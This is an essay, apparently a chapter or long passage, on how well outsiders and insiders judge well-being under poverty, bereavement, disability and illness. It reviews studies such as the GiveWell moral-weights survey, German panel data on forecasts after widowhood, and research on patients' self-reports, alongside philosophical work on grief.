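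It is unclear why people adapt less to poverty. A stable disability causes much the same problems every week, whereas a poor household may face a rent increase one month and a broken boiler the next, so people may keep noticing their poverty. Hoping to escape poverty may also make people adapt less, as the Michigan ostomy patients who were waiting for a reversal adapted less than those who knew their condition was permanent.

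Kahneman also changed his mind about how national income affects life satisfaction. In 2006, he and his colleagues wrote that average life satisfaction rises little, if at all, once national income exceeds $10,000 per person, and suggested adaptation as one possible reason for income's weak effect. Two years later, he concluded that people from Norway to Sierra Leone seem to judge their lives by a common standard of material prosperity. In remarks quoted in the Marginal Revolution blog post *Daniel Kahneman on happiness and wealth* (2008), he acknowledged that this contradicted what researchers had believed ten years earlier. On this view, people in poor countries do not adapt to being poor, at least in how they rate their lives.

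### What do poor people value?

Outsiders can also be wrong about what poor people want. Coleman describes a study by Schroeder and Epley (2020) in which charity donors predicted how homeless people would rate their own needs on a scale from 1 to 10. Donors expected 8.84 for physical needs such as food, and 6.81 for psychological needs such as meaning and purpose. Homeless people rated both at about 8.5, so the donors were nearly right about physical needs but underestimated psychological ones.

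The largest body of evidence comes from GiveWell, a charity evaluator that has to compare programs that prevent deaths with programs that give poor families money. It uses "moral weights", which express the value of each benefit as a multiple of the value of doubling one person's consumption for a year. GiveWell used to set these weights by taking the median of its staff's answers. To learn what people like the recipients thought, it paid IDinsight, a research organisation, to survey people living in extreme poverty. *Lessons from Applying Value of Statistical Life and Alternate Methods* (Redfern, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that the 1,820 respondents, from four areas of Ghana and Kenya, consumed goods and services worth $329 a year on average.

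GiveWell's *Research on Moral Weights* (2019) explains the interviewers' two methods. One asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 20 in 1,000 people over ten years, and a vaccine that would cut the risk to 15 in 1,000. Respondents said how much they would pay for the vaccine, in instalments, for themselves or for their child. The average for a child under five was about $204. Vaccinating 200 children would prevent one death on average, so the value of one life comes to 200 × $204, or about $40,800. Dividing this by $286, the estimated yearly consumption of a poor recipient of cash aid, gives a moral weight of about 143.

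The other method asked respondents to imagine choosing between programs for their community. One program might save six children and give $1,000 each to five families, and the other might save five children and give $1,000 each to ten families. The interviewers raised the number of cash transfers to see when a respondent would switch.

| Source of the weights | Preventing the death of a child under five | Preventing the death of someone older |
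|---|---|---|
| GiveWell staff, August 2019 | 47 | 85 |
| Survey, payment for a vaccine | 143 | 118 |
| Survey, choice between programs | 318 | 167 |
| GiveWell, November 2019 | 100 | 100 |

Respondents valued a young child's life, relative to extra income, three to seven times as highly as GiveWell's staff had. They also valued young children above older people, whereas the staff had done the opposite. GiveWell had thought communities might prefer to save adults, who earn money and care for others. After the survey, it raised its weight for young children and treated all ages equally, citing the results and independent arguments for giving more weight to health.

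The figures are uncertain. In the choice between programs, 38% of respondents always chose to save lives, even when the alternative offered as much as $10 million in cash, and some said that life was sacred and could not be compared with money. These answers raised the average. In Ghana, where 52% always chose lives, the implied value of a life was about $201,000, with a standard error of more than $1.3 million. In Kenya, where 24% did, it was about $14,500. Dividing the Kenyan figure by $286 gives a weight of about 51, close to what the staff had assumed for a young child.

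One problem with the vaccine question was that only 34% of respondents knew at the first attempt that a risk of 1 in 100 is larger than one of 2 in 1,000. In a small pilot, making the imaginary vaccine 30 times as effective only doubled what people would pay for it, which would cut the implied value of a life to one-fifteenth. People in rich countries also respond too little to the size of a risk, so this is a weakness of the method more than of these respondents. In another document on its weights, GiveWell says it does not believe the results are a "true, credible" set of preferences.

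The refusal to trade lives for cash seems stable. IDinsight's *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods* describes a 2025 follow-up in Kenya and India that added checks on understanding and steps to make answers more realistic. The Kenyan results were similar to those from 2019, and about a quarter of respondents again said that no number of cash transfers would outweigh saving one more child's life. IDinsight could not tell whether they held a firm moral conviction or rejected the question.

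The survey used a different method from the 1978 dialysis comparison, but the disagreement runs in the same direction. GiveWell's staff put more weight on escaping poverty, relative to staying alive, than the people they wanted to help did, much as healthy people put more weight than patients on escaping dialysis. Someone who overestimated the misery of poverty would make this kind of error, because they would expect too much from extra income and might see less value in a life without it. But nobody asked the staff to predict how poor people feel, and respondents may have valued life highly because they consider it sacred, not because they find poverty bearable.

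The pattern found for illness only partly carries over to poverty. Like healthy people imagining dialysis, Americans imagining a low income expect more unhappiness than people with low incomes report. Their error about mood is probably large, because income has little effect on mood. Their error about life satisfaction is likely to shrink, or even reverse, when poverty is deep and lasts for years, since the German panel shows little sign that life satisfaction recovers. All the forecasts that researchers checked against reports came from Americans judging American incomes, so they are weak evidence of how well a donor in a rich country can imagine life on a dollar a day.

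## How well do people predict life after a loss?

The forecasters in the dialysis and income studies were mostly imagining someone else's life, but people who have just lost a spouse or a job can forecast their own. Odermatt and Stutzer (2017; journal version 2019) used such forecasts in *(Mis-)Predicted Subjective Well-Being Following Life Events*. The data came from the German Socio-Economic Panel, which interviews the same people every year. Between 1991 and 2004, interviewers asked respondents how satisfied they were with their lives and how satisfied they expected to be in five years, both on a scale from 0 to 10.

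Odermatt and Stutzer took the forecast each person gave at the first interview after becoming widowed, unemployed, disabled, married, separated or divorced, and compared it with what that person reported five years later. Neither question mentioned a particular event, so the misreading that Levine and colleagues found is unlikely here.

Newly widowed people forecast an average satisfaction of 5.80, and those still in the survey five years later averaged 6.84. Comparing these figures directly would have exaggerated the error, because older people tend to be too pessimistic about their future whether or not they have lost anyone. The economists therefore compared each person's answers with those the same person gave more than three years before the event, and adjusted for age, year, region and personal circumstances. The error is the change in forecast satisfaction just after the event minus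 the change in actual satisfaction five to six years after it, so someone who always forecasts a point too low does not add to it.

| Event | Actual change, first year | Forecast change, five years ahead | Actual change, five to six years later | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death of a spouse | −1.24 | −0.62 | +0.02 | −0.63 |
| Unemployment | −0.82 | −0.38 | −0.16 | −0.21 |
| Disability | −0.65 | −0.49 | −0.29 | −0.20 |
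| Marriage | +0.35 | +0.20 | +0.07 | +0.13 |
| Separation | −0.60 | +0.05 | 0.00 | +0.05 |
| Divorce | −0.27 | +0.10 | −0.04 | +0.14 |

A negative error means people were too pessimistic. Rounding explains small mismatches between the columns. The evidence of error is strong for widowhood and unemployment but borderline for disability and marriage, and the errors for separation and divorce could easily be due to chance.

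The newly widowed made the largest error, a little over a third of a standard deviation of life satisfaction. They expected to be 0.62 points below their old level in five years, but by then they had returned to it. Even the following year, they were 0.48 points below their old level, a smaller drop than they had predicted for five years out.

Newly married people made the opposite mistake and expected more of their happiness to last than actually did. Separated people were very unhappy at first but correctly predicted that they would recover. Perhaps many had left a bad marriage to live better. Odermatt and Stutzer found it hard to isolate the effect of divorce because German law requires couples to live apart for at least a year before divorcing. People were unhappiest in the year before the divorce, when their happiness was down 0.51 points.

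### What a new insider knows

These forecasters were insiders who already knew how bad the first months were. They didn't know how the same loss would feel years later, and most people have no earlier widowhood to learn from. The philosopher Marušić, in *The loss remains, so why does intense grief usually fade?*, describes making this mistake himself. When his mother died at 55, he was convinced that his life would always be full of pain over it, since she would stay dead and go on mattering to him, but to his surprise the pain faded.

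Odermatt and Stutzer measure how much of the change people foresee by treating a forecast as a mixture of the present and the true future:

forecast = α × present + (1 − α) × future, and so α = (forecast − future) / (present − future).

Economists call people's tendency to expect their future feelings to resemble their present ones projection bias, measured here by α. If α is 0, people correctly predict how they will feel in five years, and if it is 1, they expect to feel as they do now. For widowhood, α = (−0.617 − 0.017) / (−1.241 − 0.017) = 0.50, so the newly widowed foresaw about half of their recovery. The value of α was 0.33 for unemployment, 0.56 for disability and 0.48 for marriage.

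So it matters whom an adviser asks and when. Using a new widow's present satisfaction to estimate satisfaction in long-term widowhood would give an average error of 1.26 points, and using her forecast would give half that error. Widowed people interviewed a year later forecast a drop of only 0.27 points, and those interviewed the year after that forecast none, which was close to what happened. The panel did not ask married people to imagine being widowed, so the study can't show whether newly widowed people forecast better than married people do.

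The result for disability is less certain, because much of the error depends on which year counts as the long run. Newly disabled people forecast a long-run loss about 1.7 times as large as the one they reported after five to six years. But between three and four years after the disability began, their loss was 0.50 points, almost exactly what they had forecast, and after six years or more it was 0.37 points.

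### Adaptation or better luck?

A widow may end up happier than she expected because she gets used to being alone or because she remarries. She has failed to foresee adaptation only in the first case. Odermatt and Stutzer conclude that unforeseen adaptation explains at least part of people's prediction errors about widowhood, unemployment, disability and marriage, but their test clearly supports this for only two of the four events.

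The test looks at people whose status did not change for at least five years. A widow who never remarried cannot have been too pessimistic about her chances of remarrying, so if she was still too pessimistic about her satisfaction, she probably underestimated how well she would adapt. The error was −0.63 among people who stayed widowed, the same as for the whole group, and −0.32 among those who stayed disabled, larger than for the whole group.

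People who stayed unemployed were, if anything, too optimistic, although there were too few of them for a precise estimate. Their satisfaction did not recover over the five years, so they had no adaptation to overlook. The life satisfaction of the Germans in long-term poverty also recovered little, if at all. The newly unemployed as a whole were too pessimistic, perhaps because they underestimated their chances of finding work. Couples who stayed married were slightly too optimistic, but their error was smaller than that of all newlyweds and could be due to chance.

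The test is imperfect even for widowhood. It uses legal marital status, so a widow who found a new partner without marrying him may still count as someone whose circumstances did not change. People who became unusually gloomy after the death might also have been less likely to remarry, which would leave the gloomiest forecasters in the group that stayed widowed. The economists looked for signs of this and found none, but their data were limited.

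They also tested several ways in which the survey itself could have produced the errors:

- Pessimists may be more likely to lose their jobs. Among 358 people who lost theirs because a plant closed, the error was −0.49, more than twice as large as for the unemployed in general.
- A recent widow may hesitate to tell an interviewer that she expects to be over her husband's death. About a third of the questionnaires were filled in without an interviewer present, and the errors there were at least as large.
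- The forecast question always came second, so people may simply have adjusted their first answer. But the separated gave a low first answer and a normal forecast, so this cannot be a general rule.
- People may come to use the scale differently. Each year some respondents also rated their satisfaction a year earlier, and for widowhood and unemployment these ratings matched what people had said at the time.
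- Unhappy people may leave the survey. When the economists kept only people who gave both a forecast and a later report, the errors for widowhood, unemployment and disability stayed about the same size, while the error for marriage shrank to a third.

There is therefore good evidence that people underestimate their recovery from a spouse's death. Immune neglect or the focusing illusion could explain this, but nobody asked these respondents how often they thought about their loss, or how often they had expected to.

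### The usual course of grief

Bereavement researchers report even quicker recovery. The philosopher Dan Moller summarises their work in *Love and Death* (2007). Bonanno and colleagues found that many bereaved people, and sometimes most, grieve only briefly and soon return to normal functioning. In a study by Zisook and colleagues, nearly half of the participants did not have even mild depression after a spouse's death. Futterman and colleagues followed bereaved older people for 30 months and found that they had more depression and other psychological symptoms than a comparison group only at two months.

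These researchers mostly measured symptoms and the ability to function, whereas the German panel measured life satisfaction, which took about three years to recover fully. Moller also cites research suggesting that almost no event affects happiness for more than about three months, but the German figures contradict this for widowhood and disability.

How people feel after a death also depends on what came before it. In the German panel, people's satisfaction was already 0.45 points lower in the year before their spouse died, presumably because many were caring for a seriously ill partner. Other work by Bonanno and colleagues found that about one bereaved person in ten becomes much happier after the death. Many of those who were deeply unhappy several months after a loss had been deeply unhappy before it too.

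Some people never recover, and an average can hide them. If one widowed person in ten stayed two points below their old level for good and the other nine ended up 0.22 points above theirs, the average change would be almost exactly zero, as it was in Germany. Widowed people are also more likely to die, especially soon after the loss, although grief may not be the main reason. A man's risk of dying rises about as much after his wife goes into hospital with a hip injury as it does after she dies, which suggests that losing her practical help is part of the cause. Cholbi (2018), in *Regret, Resilience, and the Nature of Grief*, expects grief to be harder to resolve for people who had a troubled relationship with the person who died. But Bonanno describes a study that followed about 1,500 married people for nearly ten years, in which those who coped well with losing a spouse had had marriages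 much like everyone else's.

An adviser who tells a new widow that most people recover is right, but does not know whether she will.

### Does quick recovery cost us insight?

Recovery seems like good news, since it means bereavement causes less misery than outsiders and the newly bereaved expect. Moller agrees that recovery is good for the mourner, but he also finds something regrettable in it.

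He first argues that people who recover quickly probably do so because they adapt, not because they never loved their spouses much. They made sacrifices for their spouses and suffered over their spouses' smallest misfortunes, which is better evidence of love than anything that happens after the death. People also recover quickly from other losses, such as being denied tenure, and nobody thinks that junior professors don't care about tenure.

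Moller's main argument is that mourners who recover lose some understanding of their loss, because emotions are part of how people perceive that something is good or bad. People with certain emotional disorders do badly at games of chance because bad outcomes no longer strike them as bad. Psychopaths know that they are hurting someone, but seem unable to grasp why it matters. Likewise, a widow who no longer grieves still knows that her husband is dead, but according to Moller she no longer takes in how much she has lost, even though the loss is as great as it was on the day he died. He calls this a kind of benign "blindness". Since most people would rather understand their situation than be pleasantly deluded about it, he concludes that they have a reason to regret recovering so fast.

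For readers who don't care about this kind of insight, he imagines the Super-resilient, people who would risk their lives for their husbands and wives but would shrug and turn on the television if their spouse died. They never grieve, and most of us find them disturbing. If so, we already accept that there can be something wrong with a painless recovery.

An opponent could point to the opposite extreme, the Sub-resilient, whose grief is as raw after fifty years as after half an hour. The opponent could then argue that human beings fall between the two extremes and that this may be the best position. Moller replies that even the best compromise can involve a real loss. For example, most people care more for their own children than for strangers, and may be right to, but they can still be troubled that strangers matter so little to them. He does not claim that people would be better off grieving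 for longer, and he thinks his argument would still hold if grief usually lasted years instead of months.

The Super-resilient, however, feel nothing at all, so their example shows that an absence of grief is disturbing but leaves open whether a few months of grief is enough. Preston-Roedder and Preston-Roedder (2017), in *Grief and Recovery*, think it can be, because brief but intense sadness may give someone a lasting understanding of the loss. Moller could reply that this understanding fades, but he would then need evidence that people who have recovered value their dead spouses less than they did while grieving. The bereavement studies he cites don't provide this evidence because they measured distress.

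Cholbi argues against the comparison with perception. Grief is a process that can include anger, anxiety and even joy, and in it the mourner works out how to relate to someone who has died. For example, when a woman who followed a parent into medicine loses that parent, she may realise that she was seeking approval she can no longer get, or she may see more clearly why the work is worth doing. She could learn this in weeks, while someone else could suffer for years and learn nothing, so the length of the suffering doesn't show how much a mourner has learned. Cholbi still accepts part of Moller's conclusion, because he thinks a quick recovery is regrettable when the mourner wastes the chance to understand herself. But whether she has wasted it has to be judged case by case, and can't be determined by measuring distress.

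Aaron Smuts thinks Moller is wrong about why recovering from a loss is dismaying. In *Love and Death: The Problem of Resilience*, he argues that people dread getting over a death because they will no longer care for the person they loved, and that failing to see how much that person mattered is a lesser worry. His objection works only if recovery means ceasing to care. Cholbi denies that it does, because a healthy mourner stays attached to the dead person in a new way.

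### Low distress and low importance

Moller also argues that a quick recovery implies the person who died was not so important to the survivor. A baseball player is important to his team if it struggles without him and can't easily replace him. By the same standard, a wife was less important to her husband than she would have liked to think if he is content again within months and soon remarries. He may have needed a companion very much, but it seems someone else could fill the role.

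Preston-Roedder and Preston-Roedder reply that this standard suits organisations better than people. A team exists to win games, so a player matters to it only by helping it win. A person also cares about what kind of life she has, and a husband can shape that by awakening her love of dance or making her question convictions she had taken for granted. She keeps those changes however quickly she recovers from losing him. Her remarrying does not show that he was replaceable in the way that matters. Parents are enchanted by their own baby's smile without thinking it better than other babies' smiles, and having a second child does not show that any other child could have taken the first one's place.

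This reply seems right about love, but Moller's argument still supports a smaller point. If a widow's daily happiness soon returns to normal, it depended on her husband less than the couple probably believed. Outsiders and the newly bereaved misjudge this dependence, which is what the German figures measure.

Little lasting distress does not show that little was lost, whether Moller or his critics are right. The average widowed German was as satisfied with life five years after the death as before it, so by that measure the marriage was by then worth nothing to the survivor. Moller would say that survivors can no longer feel what the marriage was worth. His critics would say that many survivors know very well, and would tell an interviewer who asked about the marriage instead of their satisfaction with life.

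## Are insiders' reports of their own lives accurate?

The findings that widowed Germans recover and that dialysis patients are in a fairly good mood both rely on self-reports (survey answers for the first, button presses for the second). Step 2 of the argument for deferring to insiders assumes that such reports are accurate. Nobody can check them by observing a person's satisfaction directly, and people can give misleading answers without meaning to.

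Many people with serious disabilities report a good quality of life when outsiders expect a bad one, which psychologists call the disability paradox. In *Misimagining the Unimaginable*, Ubel, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005) examined both patients' reports of their happiness and healthy people's predictions, and concluded that, on balance, patients misreport their well-being and healthy people mispredict it. As a hypothetical example, suppose healthy people predict a satisfaction of 3 out of 10 with some disability, disabled people report 7, and their true satisfaction is 6. Disabled people then overstate their satisfaction by one point, but healthy people underestimate it by three.

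Some kinds of misreporting raise insiders' scores and others lower them, so misreporting can make outsiders' errors look larger or smaller than they are.

### Do patients change what the scale means?

If patients come to judge their lives by lower standards, this scale recalibration raises their scores and makes outsiders' errors look larger than they are. People do adjust their standards this way. *Are They Really That Happy?* (Lacey, Fagerlin and colleagues, 2008) cites a study in which older adults rated their health higher when the top of the scale meant perfect health for someone their age than when it meant perfect health for a 20-year-old. When the researchers left the top undefined, people seemed to assume it meant perfect health for their own age.

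Some changes in how people answer reflect real changes in their lives or values. A woman who becomes disabled may come to care less about sport and more about religion, and so be more satisfied with her life than she would have been with her old priorities. Health researchers often use the term "response shift" for both this and recalibration, although only recalibration makes the score misleading. People can also reinterpret the question. Brazier, Rowen and colleagues (2017), in *Experience-based utility and own health state valuation*, mention a patient with a spinal cord injury who took a question about walking to include getting about in a wheelchair, so an outsider who saw only the answer would misunderstand how the patient lived.

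Lacey and colleagues tested for recalibration by looking at how people ranked conditions as well as how they rated them. They recruited 265 people with lung disease, 366 with diabetes and 456 with neither from an internet panel. Participants rated 23 misfortunes, including dandruff, a long commute, a bad marriage and quadriplegia, from 0 (no better than death) to 100 (ideal). They then rated short descriptions of lung disease and diabetes on the same scale, which gave a ranking of 25 conditions. If patients perceive their disease as everyone else does but use higher numbers, they should rate everything higher and rank their disease in the same place as others do.

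Both lung patients and diabetes patients ranked their own disease higher than people with neither disease did. Their average, highest and lowest ratings across all the conditions were similar to other people's. Neither patient group rated the other group's disease differently than people with neither disease did. Lacey and colleagues concluded that recalibration does not explain the gap between patients and other people.

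The evidence is much stronger for diabetes than for lung disease. Judging by the test statistics, diabetes patients rated their condition about ten points higher than people without it did, while lung patients rated theirs only about three points higher. The lung result just reached significance in a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction.

The test is also better evidence about ratings of diseases than about ratings of lives. People without either disease rated the lung condition at 54.4, so lung patients must have rated it at about 58. Yet the 115 lung patients who said their own condition was about as bad as the description rated their own quality of life at 72.3. Their lives contain much besides lung disease, which could explain the difference, but a question about one's own life also leaves more room for people to silently add "for someone in my situation".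 In this study, patients rated their own lives after working through the whole list, which most surveys don't provide, so they had dandruff and quadriplegia fresh in mind as points of comparison.

Later work is less reassuring about rating scales. Edelaar-Peeters and Stiggelbout (2013), in *Anticipated adaptation or scale recalibration?*, cite a 2011 paper by Lacey, Loewenstein and Ubel as support for recalibration. They also tested for it by comparing a rating scale with a time trade-off, reasoning that what "0.7" means to a patient may change but the length of a year does not. They interviewed 44 people with new spinal cord injuries at Dutch rehabilitation centers soon after admission, before discharge, and some months after they had gone home.

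Shortly before discharge, patients rated their health at 0.67 on the rating scale, but from home they rated that same period at 0.59. Their time trade-off values barely differed, at 0.62 and 0.61. Edelaar-Peeters and Stiggelbout tentatively concluded that patients had recalibrated the rating scale. If so, their standards had risen, since they gave the same period a lower score. A fall in standards is what would make patients look happier than they are. Perhaps they had compared themselves with other patients while in the center and with healthy people once they were home.

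The researchers acknowledge that poor memory could also explain the lower score. They argue that it should also have affected the time trade-off, but that method was so noisy that an error could easily have gone undetected. After their first interview, for example, patients' trade-off forecasts turned out 0.08 too low on average and their rating-scale forecasts 0.11 too high. The researchers treated only the rating-scale difference as an error because the trade-off difference could have been due to chance.

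### Memory and the wish not to complain

People give too much weight to peaks and endings when they look back, which can also distort insiders' reports. Suppose a patient rates her mood ten times in a week, giving +1 nine times and −2 once, when a nurse has trouble inserting a needle. Her average mood is 0.7. If she judged the week by averaging its worst and last moments, and the last was a +1, she would remember it as (−2 + 1) / 2 = −0.5. When the worst moments stand out, this bias makes insiders' reports too gloomy and outsiders' forecasts look more accurate than they are. If people mostly remember the good moments, it has the opposite effect. Researchers can detect the bias by comparing moods sampled during the week with an overall judgment made afterwards. Riis and colleagues did this with dialysis patients, whose memories matched their sampled moods.

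Memories over longer periods are less consistent. In *Breast cancer survivors' recollection of their quality of life*, women remembered being worse off on seven of ten measures than they had reported at the time. On 100-point scales, their remembered physical functioning averaged 66.9, against 78.9 in their original reports, and their remembered ability to work and do daily activities averaged 41.5, against 71.9. But their memory of overall quality of life did not differ reliably from their original reports.

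*Agreement between retrospectively and contemporaneously collected patient-reported outcome measures* found that patients remembered their health before a hip or knee replacement almost as they had described it before the operation. *A comparison of conventional and retrospective measures of change in symptoms* found that gall bladder patients exaggerated their earlier symptoms more than hernia patients did. People who have recovered thus tend to remember their illness as somewhat worse than they said it was at the time, but the size of the error depends on the illness and the question asked.

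A patient may also hide how bad she feels to avoid seeming like a complainer or upsetting the people who look after her. This would raise insiders' scores and make outsiders look too pessimistic. Researchers can check for this by comparing answers given to an interviewer with answers given in private, and by asking about other things people might play down. The dialysis patients in Michigan reported their mood on a handheld computer, and they were willing to rate their general health as poor.

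Damschroder, Muroff and colleagues (2005), in *A Reversal in the Public/Patient Discrepancy*, found that pain patients gave lower values for pain than people without it did. The researchers had expected outsiders to underestimate conditions like pain that have no clear outward signs. If all patients put on a brave face, they should rate life with any illness higher than outsiders do, but pain patients seem to be an exception. They could still be playing down their pain, but then outsiders would be underestimating it by even more than the study suggests.

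Patients may put on a brave face when they judge their own health. Krabbe, Tromp and colleagues (2011), in *Are patients' judgments of health status really different from the general population?*, used a method that could help with this problem. Two weeks before the interviews, patients described their own health on a standard form. The researchers then put a card with that description among the imaginary health states the patients had to judge, without telling them. A patient who does not recognize her own card has no reason to be brave about it, so researchers could compare her judgment of the card with her open judgment of her own health. A gap would not prove that she was hiding anything, because a five-line card leaves out most of her life.

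### Who is missing from the sample?

Surveys of patients miss those who have died and many who are too ill to answer. Suppose 80 of 100 patients would rate their lives at 6 and the other 20 at 3, but those 20 die or are too ill to take part. The survey average is 6, although the average for all 100 was 5.4. An outsider who predicted 5 for the whole group would have been 0.4 too low, but would appear to be 1.0 too low when compared with the survey.

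Brazier and colleagues note that large surveys asking people to value their own health can miss some of the sickest and unhappiest. People in poor health may be unable to do a time trade-off, which asks how many years of life they would give up to be in full health, and researchers hesitate to put that question to someone with an incurable disease. People whose condition has made them especially unhappy may also refuse. In a Swedish survey of about 46,000 people, only 0.1% reported severe problems with mobility, so estimates for this group rest on a few dozen answers. Brazier and colleagues calculate that finding 200 people in one of the rarer health states could mean screening a million, and some of those 200 would refuse to take part.

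Researchers can look for this bias by comparing the first answers of people who later drop out and people who stay. In their study of permanent and reversible ostomies, Smith and colleagues found no reliable difference in first-week scores between the two groups. However, eight patients had left the study because they died or their health declined, and the researchers concluded that the remaining patients were healthier than ostomy patients in general. First-week scores also don't measure how someone felt when an infection set in two months later. The bias is probably small for stable conditions such as well-controlled diabetes and larger for advanced cancer, where the people who can answer a questionnaire this month may differ considerably from those who could last month.

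### Why do former patients give lower values?

In *Misremembering colostomies?*, Smith, Sherriff and colleagues (2006) surveyed 195 people who had been given a colostomy, an opening in the abdomen through which stool leaves the large bowel. Surgeons had since reversed it for 100 of them, restoring normal bowel function. The study also surveyed 567 members of the public online. On a time trade-off measure, current patients valued life with a colostomy much more highly than former patients did. Former patients' values were similar to the public's, even though former patients seem like ideal judges because they have lived both with and without a colostomy.

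If experience alone made people value a condition more highly, former patients should have valued it about as highly as current patients did. Smith and colleagues suggest that former patients misremembered life with a colostomy, relying on a theory of how it must have affected them. If so, current patients are the better guide to life with the condition. The women who remembered their cancer treatment as worse than they had reported at the time may have made the same mistake.

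Current patients may instead be the ones who are wrong, because they have lost sight of how much the colostomy has worsened their lives. *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility* (Loewenstein and Ubel, 2008) opens with a passage from a Stefan Zweig story whose narrator was not unhappy in his old life, but has since learned to expect so much more of every feeling that he can hardly judge how happy he was. A former patient may have the same difficulty after months of swimming and travelling without thinking about the bag. Current patients, as Brazier and colleagues note, may find full health hard to imagine after years of illness. A patient who has forgotten how good full health was would give up too few years of life to get it back, and so value her condition too highly.

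But current patients have not entirely forgotten the value of normal bowel function. Loewenstein and Ubel asked colostomy patients to imagine they had ten years to live and say how much of that time they would give up for normal bowel function. The median answer was 18 of the 120 months, which values life with a colostomy at 0.85 of life without one.

Former patients may also be remembering accurately, because their experience could have been worse than that of patients with a permanent colostomy. Most of them had presumably been waiting for a reversal, and the patients in the later ostomy study who were waiting for one did not adapt. If the former patients never got used to the colostomy either, both groups' reports could be accurate.

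A study could separate these explanations by following people from before a colostomy reversal to some time after it. If their valuations were already low while they were waiting, the difference between former and current patients would come from their different experiences. If the valuations fell only after the operation, researchers would need to compare remembered moods with moods sampled at the time. This would show whether former patients misremember their moods as worse than they were, or remember them accurately but now value them less. In the second case, nobody need have made a factual mistake. *It Must be Awful for Them* (2006), an earlier paper on lung disease, argues that patients and the public may differ because they judge from different points of reference, with neither group simply over- or undervaluing the illness. After a reversal, a former patient judges a colostomy from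 normal health, just as the public does.

### Does the gap depend on the measuring method?

Krabbe and colleagues suspected that much of the gap between patients' and the public's valuations comes from how researchers measure them. They asked 48 Dutch cancer patients, 27 people with rheumatoid arthritis and 212 members of the public to judge the same 17 imaginary health states. The states came from a version of the EQ-5D, the questionnaire used in the Sheffield study, that has three levels for each kind of problem. Participants ranked cards describing the states from best to worst, then placed the cards on a single rating scale, spacing them to show how much better one state was than another. Finally, they valued each state separately by time trade-off, over ten years.

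The three groups ranked the states in nearly the same order, and their ratings differed only moderately. In the time trade-off, patients gave almost every state a higher value than the public did. After adjusting for the problems in each state, cancer patients' values were 0.07 higher than the public's and arthritis patients' were 0.12 higher, or about eight and 14 months out of the ten years. On the rating scale, cancer patients' values were 0.05 lower than the public's, and arthritis patients' were about the same. Krabbe and colleagues concluded that the gap largely disappears when people compare many states side by side.

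They blame the role of time in the trade-off. Many people refuse to give up any length of life, and how they feel about ten more years may depend on their age. The patients were in their sixties on average, about 20 years older than the public sample. The time trade-off may therefore have measured the groups' attitudes to a shorter life as well as their views of illness. This possibility is a problem for Edelaar-Peeters and Stiggelbout, who used the method as a stable measure for detecting recalibration.

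The experiment cannot show whether time is responsible, because the time trade-off was also the only method in which people judged one state at a time, and it always came last. Judging states one at a time changed people's answers in *It Must be Awful for Them*, where it made both patients and healthy people distinguish less sharply between mild and severe lung disease. The groups were also small. The 48 cancer patients had been diagnosed only weeks earlier, and 19 of them reported no problems on any of the five health questions, so those 19 had little more experience of the severe states on the cards than healthy people did.

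*Patient and general population values for luminal and perianal fistulising Crohn's disease*, a later study of a chronic inflammation of the gut, supports the idea that willingness to trade time matters. Patients gave a description of severe disease a time trade-off value of 0.73, while the public gave it 0.65. But 30% of the patients would not give up any time to avoid it, compared with 10% of the public. For mild disease, more than half of each group refused to trade any time, and the groups' average values were almost identical.

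Krabbe's rankings are consistent with those of Lacey and colleagues, whose American patients ranked their own disease higher than other people did. Nearly all the cards in Krabbe's Dutch experiment described imaginary combinations of problems, and Lacey's patients also judged diseases they did not have much as other people did. Comparing many conditions side by side seems to remove much of the disagreement about illnesses in general, but not about an illness that one group lives with.

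## If outsiders mispredict feelings, are insiders' valuations right?

Step 3 of the argument for deferring to insiders claims that feelings settle how good or bad a condition is. If so, the dialysis patients in Michigan had little to gain from a cure, because they were already in nearly as good a mood as healthy people. But Torrance found, in research that Loewenstein and Ubel cite, that many dialysis patients would give up more than half of their remaining years for normal kidneys. The colostomy patients Loewenstein and Ubel studied were also in a normal mood, yet they would typically give up 18 months out of ten years to live without a colostomy.

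Patients may care about more than mood. Or, as outsiders to health, they may overestimate how much happier it would make them.

The Michigan patients' figures show roughly how much a bad forecast could explain. Their mood averaged 0.70, and they imagined it would average 1.16 in a life without kidney disease. If they cared only about mood, and thought a year in a neutral mood (0) was no better than being dead, they would value a year on dialysis at 0.70 / 1.16 = 0.60 of a healthy year. That is close to the 0.57 that Churchill and colleagues measured among other haemodialysis patients. But the healthy participants' mood averaged only 0.83, which would put the value at 0.70 / 0.83 = 0.84. On these assumptions, patients would give up 40% of their remaining years to be healthy, when the improvement in mood would justify giving up only 16%.

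The close match is partly luck, because the result depends on which mood counts as no better than being dead. If it is −2, the bottom of the scale, the patients' forecast implies a value of 2.70 / 3.16 = 0.85, and the measured moods imply 0.95. Depending on the mood chosen, a mistaken forecast could explain nearly all of what dialysis patients would give up, or only about a third of it.

Loewenstein and Ubel describe an experiment that supports the other explanation, that people care about more than mood. It used an exercise in which people recall good and bad events from their own past and consider whether their feelings faded faster than they expected. In an earlier study, people who did this exercise gave higher ratings to the quality of life with paraplegia or a below-the-knee amputation. In the new experiment, participants valued life with paraplegia, a colostomy, an amputation or chronic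 pain, by time trade-off or standard gamble, and the researchers chose at random who did the exercise first. The exercise made no significant difference to the valuations for any condition or method. If people based their valuations only on how they expected to feel, better forecasts should have raised those valuations.

That is useful evidence, but both methods give noisy answers, so the experiment could have missed a small rise. The participants were also imagining an illness, so the experiment can't show why patients would trade years of life for a cure.

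### Value as felt experience

*Interpretations of utility and their implications for the valuation of health* (Dolan and Kahneman, 2008) distinguishes experienced utility, which is how an outcome feels, from decision utility, which is how much people want it. Economists mostly measure decision utility, for instance by time trade-off, but Dolan and Kahneman think experienced utility is the better basis for valuing health.

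The best argument for their view is that a measure based on choices can't reveal a bad choice. If whatever people choose counts as best for them, an addict who takes more of the drug is by definition better off, whereas a measure of feelings could show that he is worse off. Kahneman and Sugden (2005) add that people's preferences suffer from the same errors as their forecasts. Someone may want to avoid dialysis only because she wrongly expects to be miserable, and researchers who measure feelings directly may avoid that mistake. The usual surveys do little to correct it. *Sick but satisfied* (Dolan, Kavetsos and Tsuchiya, 2013) points out that they typically describe a health state without indicating what living in it feels like.

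Insiders' time trade-offs have the same weakness. As Brazier and colleagues explain, a patient who values her own health this way is stating a preference about an imagined future in which she stays as she is for, say, ten years and then dies. So people who think that only feelings matter accept step 3 but should reject the conclusion that insiders' valuations should prevail. They would use patients' moods and ignore how many years patients would trade.

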